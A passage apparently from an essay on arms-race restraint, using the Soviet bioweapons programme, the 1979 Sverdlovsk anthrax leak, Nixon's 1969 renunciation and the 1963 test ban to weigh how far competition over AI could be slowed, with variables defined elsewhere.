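The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded the kind of programme the treaty banned. The treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet Union and the United States each had to guess whether the other was obeying it. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme's staff assumed the Americans were cheating too.

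American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false stories of a secret American programme. If so, Washington raised the Soviet estimate of q on purpose, presumably to make its rival waste money. It is hard to know how much the belief in an American programme drove Soviet leaders, because a secret arsenal would also have been attractive if they had known that the Americans had disarmed. In that case R would have been smaller, but V might have been larger.

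In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. Matthew Meselson, Jeanne Guillemin and colleagues investigated in the early 1990s and identified at least 66 deaths. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. A Russian law promised the families better pensions in April 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the military's responsibility the following month.

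The loss therefore fell on Soviet citizens who did not know that the laboratory was making weapons. Secrecy kept s low even though the deaths were on Soviet territory, because few people outside the authorities knew whom to blame. The programme continued after the accident, and production moved to Kazakhstan.

The belief about American cheating was tested directly in December 1991, when Alibek joined a Soviet delegation visiting former American weapons sites. He concluded from their condition that the American programme had ended long ago. According to his memoir, his superiors still wanted a report saying it was continuing, and he resigned soon afterwards. Yeltsin banned the work in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and much of the money had gone. The effect of the corrected belief is difficult to separate from that of a much larger K.

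### Cases of restraint

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited further work to defensive research. He did this without any Soviet promise, since the decision did not depend on Moscow following.

Nixon could ignore q because V and R were both small. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had made the same argument about atomic bombs in 1949. Advisers also warned that germ weapons were cheap enough for poor countries to copy, so an American programme would help spread a danger to the United States itself. If V and R are each 1, q is 0.9, D is 100 and s is 1, the threshold in the rule is 0.84. If V and R are each 10 instead, it is 0.34.

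The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed similar reasoning. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the Soviets to cheat if they could do so safely, and would accept a ban only if successful cheating couldn't seriously affect the military balance. The treaty also left underground testing legal, so each side kept most of V while sparing its own population the fallout.

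In both cases, officials were willing to hold back because they thought they could tolerate cheating by the other side. This offers some hope for limits on AI between nuclear powers, if Fearon is right that their arsenals would survive a rival's lead in AI. People who think AI would be decisive will see the cases as irrelevant, since neither germ weapons nor extra tests would have let one superpower defeat the other.

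### How far AI differs

Truman could start or stop work on the hydrogen bomb with one directive because the government paid for it and was its only customer. The weapon also had no known peaceful use, so nearly all of V came from the contest with the Soviet Union. AI companies have private investors and many customers. If Chinese developers stopped, an American company would still gain much from a better model and would still fear its domestic competitors. Correcting estimates of the foreign rival would therefore probably do less to slow AI than it could have done to slow the hydrogen bomb. Merging the companies into one national project would remove the domestic rivals, but the Manhattan Project, the usual model for such a merger, continued after Germany dropped out of the race.

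AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviets took four years to match the first atomic bomb and three to match the first American superbomb, whereas Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months. Rivals can copy published methods and train on a leading model's answers, so York's point that a successful test helps the other side applies more strongly to AI. Restraint is also harder to check. Satellites could count launch sites, and a large nuclear test leaves traces in the air, but a photograph of a data centre can't show what its computers are training.

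An AI disaster could happen by accident. Nixon could rely on nuclear retaliation to deter a germ attack, but the threat of retaliation would not prevent an accident in a rival's laboratory or one's own. The closest precedents are the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the nuclear bombs that fell on North Carolina, which killed or endangered citizens of the country that had taken the risk.

Like the fear of misaligned AI, the fear of igniting the atmosphere concerned a danger to everyone, but physicists could study it with equations they already trusted. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a very capable system will behave. In the survey of AI researchers, more than a third gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. That is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the researchers were judging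 the whole future of AI and Compton was judging a single kind of explosion. But no AI developer has published a calculation that comes close to meeting Compton's reported limit.
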